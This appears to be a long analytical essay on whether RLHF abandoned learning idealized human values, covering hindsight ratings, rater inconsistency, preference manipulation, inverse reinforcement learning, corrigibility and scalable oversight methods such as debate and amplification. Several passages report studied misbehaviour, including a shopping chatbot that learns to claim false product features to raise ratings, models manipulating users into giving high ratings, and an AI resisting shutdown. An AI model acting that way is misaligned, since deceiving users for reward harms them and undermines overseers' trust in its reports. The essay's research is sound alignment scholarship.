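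Someone who asks a shopping chatbot about televisions usually rates the conversation before the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) distinguish the advice's "foresight value", which is what the person expects to gain, from its "hindsight value", which depends on what happens afterward. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by exaggerating. They propose simulating an outcome and showing it to the rater before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by making false ones. They argue that this works even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot's answer can't influence the simulation's errors.

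They tested the idea on small Llama models that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the prices and features of the three products. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8. A larger Llama model played the customers and supplied the training ratings.

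When the ratings came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction and the true score rose together. Two hundred people then tried the finished shopping chatbots:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
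|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the chatbots equally good.

The shop was a favorable test for hindsight because customers couldn't check anything before paying, and whether they had bought well depended mostly on a single fact. Nobody can simulate as reliably how a user will feel ten years after leaving a marriage. Liang and colleagues accept that longer and more complicated situations will need other kinds of simulation.

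Another option is to ask people again after an answer has had real consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes a browser extension that asks for a rating right after a chatbot conversation, then asks again when the user opens an email that seems related. Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Participants revised their trust in the answer 40 times, 32 of them downward. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

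The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities the researchers analyzed (p = 0.045), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people had judged better the second time, changed their expectations, or been swayed by hindsight bias. Their extension shows that developers can collect delayed ratings in everyday use, but there isn't yet enough evidence that developers should prefer those ratings.

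### When people like an answer they may later regret

People can also approve of an answer that goes against their own values, much as Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattering advice. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

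A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning the risk that a conversation would have such an effect. It takes three forms:

- *Reality distortion*: the AI may lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming an imagined government plot.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
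- *Action distortion*: the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI, for example by sending a partner messages that it wrote.

Claude models graded each conversation from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076 percent, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the research puts severe value judgment distortion at about 1 in 2,100 and severe action distortion at 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 percent of those about software. At the 0.076 percent rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

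To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers graded more than 500,000 others that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three forms. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's scripts or adopted its moral judgments. Some of these users said of messages Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me". But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average.

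The fall in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers identified many of those cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret something tend to rate it badly. The result for false beliefs matters more for proposals to delay ratings, because most of these users went on believing what the AI had confirmed and would probably give it another thumbs-up if asked later.

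The ratings also call for caution because the people who press the buttons may not be typical users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favored disempowering answers, as users' thumbs-up ratings did. Anthropic had trained the model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. The share of disempowering answers changed little as the model picked from more answers, so it evidently neither amplified nor corrected the users' preference. The AI grader that classified the answers was unreliable, and sometimes classified answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

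The high ratings may not be impulsive. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Patients defer to doctors, and a person who hates writing difficult messages might decide, after careful thought, to let an AI write them. The researchers say that deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions against one's values. Their grading can't show whether it does, because it records how much a user delegated and not whether the user would endorse delegating. Anthropic also stresses that users actively asked for these answers and usually accepted them with little resistance. To distinguish a considered wish to defer from an impulse, researchers would have to ask the users.

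### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Asking people what they prefer only helps if they have a preference, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have none until asked. They draw on 60 years of psychology and survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers "non-attitudes". People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and survey results shift considerably when "I don't know" is an option.

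People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose option A over option B but put a higher value on B when judging each separately. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that wording can also change people's choices, for example when "90 percent survive" is reworded as "10 percent die."

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in two public datasets. PRISM, the multi-country dataset, contained 44 cases in which a person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers sorted these cases by likely cause:

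| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that no insurrection leader can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

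These proportions describe only ratings that were already inconsistent. In about 80 percent of the 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, the two scores were less than 15 points apart. Some of the larger differences may have arisen because PRISM participants could see several models' answers side by side, and a greeting may deserve a lower score next to a better one.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, records how harmful people consider various prompts. When two prompts meant the same thing, their scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

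Standard RLHF could tolerate much of this, because random choices largely cancel out, as careless mistakes do. If a rater would choose A in 75 percent of contexts, the Bradley–Terry formula can treat that as a mild preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable for constructed preferences. Ratings can mislead when people without a view all respond to the same irrelevant cue. Suppose 60 percent of raters have real preferences, split evenly between a short answer and a long one, and the other 40 percent have none and pick the long answer because it looks thorough. The long answer then wins 70 percent of comparisons and gets a reward about 0.85 points higher.

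In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, but this doesn't prove that the new verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a trained model.

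They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Both datasets use scores instead of comparisons, and a rater who can't score "Hi there!" consistently might still reliably prefer it to an insult. The problem is probably worst for questions about politics, harm or emotional support.

### Could a rater's state of mind bias the reward?

Working conditions may also influence ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and suicide, may come to favor answers that give the user immediate comfort and validation. Many raters work for the same few contractors, so their preferences could shift together.

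If a fraction f of ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, then the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this shift, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. At an optimization pressure of β = 10, that would raise a policy's chance of giving the comforting answer from 50 percent to about 77 percent.

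These numbers are illustrations. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes how people compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose an audit that would give models 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and unconditionally their answers validate the user. If strained raters had shaped a model, this validation should appear mostly in its answers to distressing prompts.

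The audit could reveal that pattern but not its cause, since a company might have deliberately trained its model to be warm with distressed users. A more direct test, which only the companies that hold the rating records can run, would check whether individual raters come to favor validating answers as they read more disturbing material.

### When the AI changes what people want

In the cases so far, a better-informed or calmer version of the person could in principle correct the rating. This no longer works when the AI influences what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them now, and he doesn't want to be shown them in the future even if he comes to believe them. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes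 a believer and then wants to always see them.

Carroll and colleagues represent each state of mind with its own reward function. Bob now scores a conspiracy video at −100, but if he came to believe the conspiracy, he would score it at +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur gets −100 for the first video and +100 for each one after that. It breaks even after two videos, so over three or more its best policy is to convert him. The table shows what happens under this rule and four others.

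| Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | The system converts him, because his later enjoyment outweighs his first objection |
| Bob at the end | The system may change him in any way that leaves him satisfied |
| Bob at the start | If he was already a believer when he gave his ratings, the system keeps him one |
| Bob as he would have become without the AI | The system can't help him grow beyond that |
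| Every possible Bob, all of whom must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | The system does nothing |

A system that serves a person's earlier self can still change that person in ways the later self rejects, even though it may seem to have no reason to change anyone. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that follows this wish exactly pushes him into writing poetry, and once he is a poet, he is miserable and wants to stop.

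They compared eight such rules and found that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. A system that plans further ahead has more ways to influence people, while a short-sighted one may serve clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose. They consider RLHF for language models close to the rule that judges the system by what people want at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it.

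The mathematics also doesn't determine which influence is legitimate. If the videos were lessons that a reluctant student came to love, the numbers could stay the same and most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues deliberately use simple examples, and they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. But their examples show that a developer who collects ratings at a particular time has also chosen which of a person's changing preferences to judge by.

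### Is a delayed rating a reflective one?

Delaying a rating brings it closer to idealized values when the rater was missing only a fact. The customer who learns that the television lacks 8K resolution knows more, which is one of the conditions in Yudkowsky's definition, and nothing suggests that their values have changed.

That case depends on the assumption in Liang and colleagues' theory that a person's underlying preferences stay fixed while their information improves. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Suppose the chatbot persuades the customer that resolution doesn't matter. The customer later learns that the television lacks 8K, feels no regret and gives a high rating. Delaying the rating doesn't help here, because the persuasion has already worked by then. This couldn't easily happen in the experiment, because the researchers had told participants what they needed.

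Developers could copy that feature by recording what a user wants before the conversation and judging the outcome against it. This would expose a chatbot that talks customers out of their requirements. But it would also penalize a good tutor or therapist, whose job is partly to change what people want, and it would favor the outcome in which Derek is a poet and miserable.

A delay also doesn't guarantee reflection. Christiano's overseer was supposed to spend hours considering an action, with help, before it took effect, but someone who rates an answer 44 hours later may have spent none of that time thinking about it. Researchers could find out how much this matters by asking the same people for a quick rating, a delayed one, and one after several hours with the best arguments on each side. If the delayed and reflective ratings usually agreed, waiting would be an easier substitute for reflection.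 Neither Liang and colleagues nor the team behind the browser extension made that comparison.

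## Was there an idealized target that could have been learned instead?

Critics who say RLHF gave up on idealized values assume that developers could have taught a machine those values another way. The obvious way is to watch what people do, work out where they go wrong, and infer what they would have done without the mistakes. Researchers call the general method inverse reinforcement learning because it works backward from behavior to the reward behind it.

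### Why behavior doesn't reveal values by itself

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't work without further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs:

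behavior = planner(reward)

An observer sees only the left side and has to find both unknowns on the right. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

Their example is a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens, so she has a full house. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could be holding, only the other two tens would beat her. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could give up the hand, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and, judging by the cards, be almost certain she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big and, judging by his confidence, think she will probably lose. Calling is sensible under both explanations, even though they give her exactly opposite goals.

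Armstrong and Mindermann agree that watching more hands, including some in which Alice knows Bob's cards, works in practice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people behave. They proved that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. An AI that assumes nothing about people's mistakes therefore can't rule out that it is serving them very badly. Whatever it does, its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

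The same ambiguity affects ratings. Suppose raters pick a flattering answer over a correction 60 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people tend to choose what they value more and otherwise err at random, so it gives flattery a reward 0.41 points higher. A formula that assumed people tend to choose what they value *less* would give the correction the extra 0.41 points and predict every choice equally well. The second assumption is implausible for choices in general, but it may be true of flattery, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which assumption is right.

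One might hope to escape by preferring the simplest explanation. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that simplicity favors bad explanations. At least three are about as short as a bare description of what people do:

- People want exactly what they do and never make mistakes.
- People want nothing and act from fixed habits.
- People always do what they want least.

An explanation we would accept has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra detail makes the explanation longer, but they can't prove it because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. They did prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so we can't use simplicity to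 tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

People still work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that we didn't learn these from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, will let machines work out what people want too.

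RLHF also depends on a crude assumption about human error, so this result does not justify learning from ratings. But learning idealized values, the target critics prefer, would take a much better assumption, because the learner has to decide which choices to correct and in what direction, and the data alone cannot determine that.

### What Yudkowsky thought people should build first

Extrapolated volition is the most developed description of an idealized target, but Yudkowsky himself doesn't recommend it for the first powerful AI. Item 24 of his 2022 list contrasts two approaches to alignment. One is to build a "Sovereign" whose goals exactly match people's extrapolated volition, so that it is safe to leave running even if it doesn't let people stop it. The other is to build a "corrigible" AI, which doesn't share all our values but lets people correct it or switch it off.

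He considers both unworkable with present methods. He thinks a Sovereign's values would be too complex to teach on a first try. He considers corrigibility less unworkable than CEV, "but still lethally unworkable", because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. He compares training an AI to be corrigible to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. Elsewhere in the list he insists that he is asking only for a significant chance that anyone survives, not for an AI with exact human values.

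People still argue about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky abandoned coherent extrapolated volition. Some say he considered it obsolete almost as soon as he published it in 2004. Its defenders reply that he ruled it out only as a first goal, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* supports them. It describes extrapolated volition as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence, if its builders trust their ability to align it perfectly with a very complicated target. It adds that a project might agree on this goal for its second AI, but that the first should probably be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited tasks.

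A more substantive dispute is whether there is a single answer to extrapolate to. The result may depend on the order of improvements, such as whether people become more knowledgeable or kinder first. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, treats extrapolated volition as a historical precursor and doesn't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It aims instead at the many different goals of the people who build and use AI now.

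An AI that tried to serve people's true preferences could also be dangerous before anyone had defined those preferences correctly. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that such an AI has a reason to override people who are not fully rational, since it could satisfy their preferences better than they can. People could correct a mistaken reward model by collecting new ratings, but they could not correct a Sovereign that had learned the wrong values.

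Critics can therefore cite Yudkowsky for the ideal, but not for the claim that RLHF displaced a workable plan to reach it.

### Critics who want neither ratings nor idealized preferences

Other critics think both sides have the wrong target. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences. They argue that preferences leave out too much of what people value, and propose that AI follow standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. This proposal resembles Gabriel's search for fair principles, and it avoids guessing what anyone would want under ideal conditions.

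The weak point is the negotiation, because somebody has to decide who has a stake, who speaks for them and what happens if they can't agree. Kazeev and Phan (2026) add in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that a fair procedure among people with harmful values may approve those values.

Kazeev and Phan would instead fix some standards in advance. An AI should aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above this "floor", it can adapt its language and conventions to the people it serves and respect their choices between legitimate values.

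Kazeev and Phan's main observation is that people ask for accuracy and honesty when they describe the AI they want, but reward whatever feels right when they react to particular answers. The median person in a rich country, for example, underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated, so an AI trained on such people's approval would tend to repeat the error. Kazeev and Phan argue that developers already train against some of these preferences and should do so openly, using measures that don't depend on approval. Developers can score an AI's forecasts against events, and its medical advice against patients' health.

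Kazeev and Phan also found a problem with judging advice only by its results. Exaggerating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to take it, so an AI that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies. The hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues tested could reward the same behavior, since a patient who recovers has little reason to rate the advice poorly. Kazeev and Phan therefore require the AI to be honest even when a lie would lead to a better outcome. Under this rule, an AI may help write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

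The developer would have to make many of the decisions about where to set the floor. Kazeev and Phan accept that the honesty standard can't be absolute, because people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so they set it somewhat above the surrounding society's usual practice. They allow an AI to leave out information when a law requires it, as the European "right to be forgotten" does, if the AI discloses the omission where it legally can. They measure the rule of law by how predictably and impartially officials apply the rules, which is weak evidence of whether the rules are just. They do answer the objections that their floor lacks democratic legitimacy and reflects a particular culture.

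A deeper problem is how to justify the floor. Kazeev and Phan describe it as what people aspire to "when reflecting on the AI they would actually want to encounter". That is a claim about idealized values, limited to a few that seem safe to predict. But they also argue that even people's coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. If so, people may not arrive at the floor by reflecting, and Kazeev and Phan would have to defend it by its results. Someone would then have to decide which results count as a society doing well.

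*The Specification Trap*, by Austin Spizzirri, argues more generally in its April 2026 version that any fixed description of values is insufficient for a highly capable, autonomous AI, whether it consists of ratings, written principles or a utility function. Spizzirri gives three reasons. The first is that records of choices don't establish what is good. The second, which draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale can represent them. The third is that an AI changes the world in ways that change what our words for values mean. For example, an assistant trained to get users' consent might gain so much trust that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. It would still have their explicit approval, but perhaps not their free choice, and the original instruction didn't distinguish the two.

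Spizzirri argues mainly that the usual remedies undermine one another. For instance, developers could handle conflicting values by keeping several objectives, but they can't work out how to weigh those objectives from people's choices alone, and the objectives change meaning as the AI operates. He traces the problem to "closure", the moment when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. He thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, so he doesn't advise abandoning RLHF for those.

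Spizzirri concedes that some fixed specification might still overcome all three problems, since he has argued only against known remedies. Parts of his argument are also weaker than he suggests. If two good options really can't be ranked, an AI that picks either one hasn't violated anyone's values, and people make such choices all the time. He also says that new ratings won't keep up with changed concepts, because raters give their ratings in the old vocabulary. But he explains the problem with consent in ordinary English, so a developer could put the same explanation in the raters' instructions.

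His alternative is an AI whose values keep developing through interaction with people, though he leaves open whether anyone can build one. Such an AI would need a way to tell improvement from drift. If it updated its values to match Bob's after his conversion to conspiracy videos, it would be following a change it had caused. Someone outside the process would have to judge which changes to accept, and that again raises the question of whose standards apply.

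### Did language models learn human values anyway?

By 2023, machines seemed to have learned a good deal about human values, even though nobody had solved these problems. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had thought. He distinguished three things that people often confuse: an AI that understands what people value, a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about bringing about good outcomes.

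Barnett granted that MIRI had always expected a very intelligent AI to understand people, but he argued that MIRI had also expected the function to be hard to get. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he illustrated the danger with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey's order left out most of what he cared about. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant, and anyone could ask it to sort good outcomes from bad ones, which it did almost as well as an average person.

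This also bears on the result about irrational agents. People often explain in writing what others want and where they went wrong, so a language model can learn the shared assumptions that choices alone don't reveal. Assumptions are still needed, because someone has to decide that those explanations are worth trusting.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and most of the replies concerned the difference between understanding those values and caring about them. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it *wants*. He later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about a genie that gets your mother out of a building by throwing her out of it. In the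 note, he wrote that the complexity of human values matters because of how much an AI would have to want, not because it would have trouble understanding them.

Another commenter pointed out that a programmer could also get moral judgments by having the AI call a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which nobody would consider progress on alignment. The reply was that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model's knowledge could be part of the system that makes the decision.

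Some participants doubted that a language model's knowledge and preferences are separate. Stephen McAleese observed that a reward model starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, so it should contain all of the original's knowledge. But Claude 2's reward model favored truthful answers more when Sharma and colleagues explicitly asked for them, which shows that a reward model may not fully use its knowledge when scoring answers. This result supports Yudkowsky's distinction between knowledge and preferences, and also Barnett's point that people can get at the knowledge by asking.

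Knowing about values may still make it easier to acquire them. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that because models understand concepts such as honesty early, those concepts are more likely to shape their motives. Natural selection couldn't have made humans aim at spreading their genes before anyone had that concept. The argument is reasonable as a claim about probabilities, and the persona experiments fit it, since training seemed to select among characters that models had already learned.

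A second line of reply concerns whether judgment as good as an average person's is good enough. Barnett thinks a higher standard is unreasonable. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to want one, using the example of a restaurant whose goals are to serve meals and satisfy customers. Suppose its objective is the sum of the two scores, and it can serve either 60 meals with a satisfaction of 30 or 100 meals with a satisfaction of zero. It chooses the second option, which scores 100 instead of 90, and gives up satisfaction entirely, even though more satisfaction always raises its score. A function can include everything people care about and still lead to disaster if it gets the trade-offs slightly wrong. The paper shows that such outcomes are possible even in simple models where researchers can enforce strong guarantees, but it doesn't show that they are likely.

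Learning idealized values would also require answers that ordinary people don't have, since nobody has a record of what humanity would want after long reflection. *Alignment: “Do what I would have wanted you to do”* proposes having a language model act as the user would have wanted, which a commenter called extrapolated volition for one person. Another commenter objected that a model trained to continue internet text would imitate what the internet contains, so if asked for the design of a working fusion power plant, it would produce a plausible fake because nobody has a real one.

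Barnett's argument supports a criticism of later developers, but not of Christiano and his coauthors, who had no model like GPT-4 to ask about human values when they chose comparisons in 2017. Later developers did have such models, and critics can reasonably ask why they kept training on raters' choices where the model's judgments were already better. But even an accurate description of good values affects a model only if training makes the model act on it. Developers could replace the raters' scores with better ones and still end up with a reward-seeking model like the late version of o3.

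## Was RLHF meant only as a first step toward scalable oversight?

Paul Christiano's main defense of RLHF is that he never expected people's unaided ratings to be enough, and that he saw RLHF as the simplest of a family of methods. The more advanced ones are now called scalable oversight, which means helping people judge AI work they couldn't judge alone, usually by giving them other AI systems to assist. If that was the plan, the inventors of RLHF hadn't given up the original ambition of learning human values in 2017. But Christiano made this case most fully in 2023, after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous and controversial, so his account needs to be checked against what he and his coauthors wrote earlier.

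### What Christiano recalled in 2023

By his own account, Christiano had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they judged best. He expected the basic version to run into trouble, and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI that behaved well in training might turn on people too quickly for them to correct it.

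He already had remedies in mind, such as giving the evaluator AI assistants. But he recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers dismissed the whole approach because human judgments seemed too expensive to train on. Every more complex scheme also learns from expensive judgments, so nobody could build one until the basic version worked. He wrote that he worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

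Christiano planned to apply RLHF to language models by mid-2018 and to have a first system with AI assistants around the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he had expected. He also thought the more advanced methods would give interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but later concluded they needed models about 100 times larger.

Christiano gave other reasons for starting with the basic version. It is hard to interest people in the speculative failures of a method that nobody has built. Much of the earlier alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF solves, and would be needed only if human feedback turned out to be too expensive. Building things also teaches people what is practical. He thinks that Yudkowsky lacks this experience and often rejects plans as too complicated when some are only slightly more complex than RLHF in which AI assistants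 help the raters.

### What the documents of the time show

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues confirms that cost was the obstacle. It emphasizes that people had to give feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, and it estimates that training on an Atari game cost about $36 for labor and $25 for computing. But neither its introduction nor its conclusion names a successor method. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, called such techniques "a step towards safe AI systems" and warned that the algorithm was only as good as the evaluator's intuition. When a simulated robot hand fooled its evaluators by seeming to hold a ball, the team drew thick white lines in the picture to help them judge depth, a small example of helping raters see better instead of hiring more of them.

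The successors appeared in three 2018 papers, each with at least one author from the 2017 team. In May, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranked learning from preferences one step above imitating people and placed debate above both. In October, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) warned that an AI trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. In November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) said that any solution that fails to scale along with AI systems "can only serve as a stopgap".

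The next year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Citing all three papers, they explained that they worked with language because an AI may have to talk to people to help them give accurate feedback. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how those raters judge. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) then described its method as a form of amplification, so OpenAI was trying the next step before ChatGPT existed.

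The clearest statement is OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. It said the company didn't expect RLHF "to be sufficient to align AGI" (artificial general intelligence) but considered it a "core building block" for the proposals it found most exciting. It also said that models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear.

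The intention is therefore well documented from May 2018 onward. For 2017, the evidence is mostly Christiano's memory, supported by his 2014 essay, in which he wrote that an approval-directed agent could oversee a more powerful successor. But these documents also show that RLHF had a second purpose. In the same 2022 statement, OpenAI called it the main technique for aligning the models it was already selling, and a company can keep using RLHF for that purpose whether or not the methods meant to succeed it ever work.

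### Amplification: a person answers with the model's help

Suppose a city receives a 500-page report recommending a new tram line and asks an AI whether the recommendation is sound. A rater with fifteen minutes can't check the AI's answers, and under ordinary RLHF would probably prefer whichever sounded more thorough.

In iterated amplification, the method of the October 2018 paper, a person answers the question with help from copies of the model in training:

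1. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the passenger forecasts are realistic and which risks the cost estimate leaves out.
2. Copies of the model answer these smaller questions.
3. The person combines the answers into a verdict. This takes value judgments, for example about how to weigh faster journeys against years of disruption for shopkeepers.
4. Developers train the model to give the same verdict directly, then repeat the process with the improved model.

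At first the model answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions the person can answer alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the person and several copies of the model working together do slightly better than one copy, and the model learns to match them. The collaboration can be very inefficient. If ten copies working together are only 10 percent better than one, the model can still improve by learning to match them.

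Nobody has to read the whole report, because the questions get narrower until each one concerns a single page or fact. Christiano and colleagues gave a similar example of asking about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they split questions and combine answers. The finished model may reach the verdict in a completely different way.

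### Debate: two models argue before a judge

In debate, two copies of a model each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the models should learn to answer honestly, because dishonest answers would lose. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

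Suppose one model defends the tram report, and the other objects that its total construction cost, the sum of 512 items, is wrong. The defender must then give a subtotal for each half of the items. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it or at least one of them is also wrong, and the critic says which. Nine rounds of halving reduce the 512 items to one, which the judge compares with the contractor's quotation, so the judge does nine additions and one check instead of 512 checks. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to settle a dispute about the number of primes below a very large number.

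They also compared the methods mathematically. Let H be a judge who can do only quick calculations, q the question and x the AI's answer. RLHF can train an AI to find an x that the judge approves:

H(q, x) = 1

With one round of rebuttal, x has to survive every possible objection y:

H(q, x, y) = 1 for all y

Each further round adds another layer of reply. The paper proves that with enough rounds and perfect play, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Real models don't play perfectly and judges make mistakes, so the paper offers this result only as an analogy.

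The original theory also assumed that the honest side could carry out impossibly long calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces new debate rules under which the honest side can win with a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that can use exponentially more.

### Recursive reward modeling: trained assistants help with harder ratings

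Recursive reward modeling is the closest to RLHF. Developers first use ordinary ratings to train assistants for tasks a rater can easily check, such as summarizing a chapter of the tram report or comparing a figure with its source. They then train a second model to review the whole report. The rater scores this model's reviews with the assistants' help, perhaps by asking them whether a criticism matches the chapter it refers to. The second model can later help raters judge a third model that designs tram networks.

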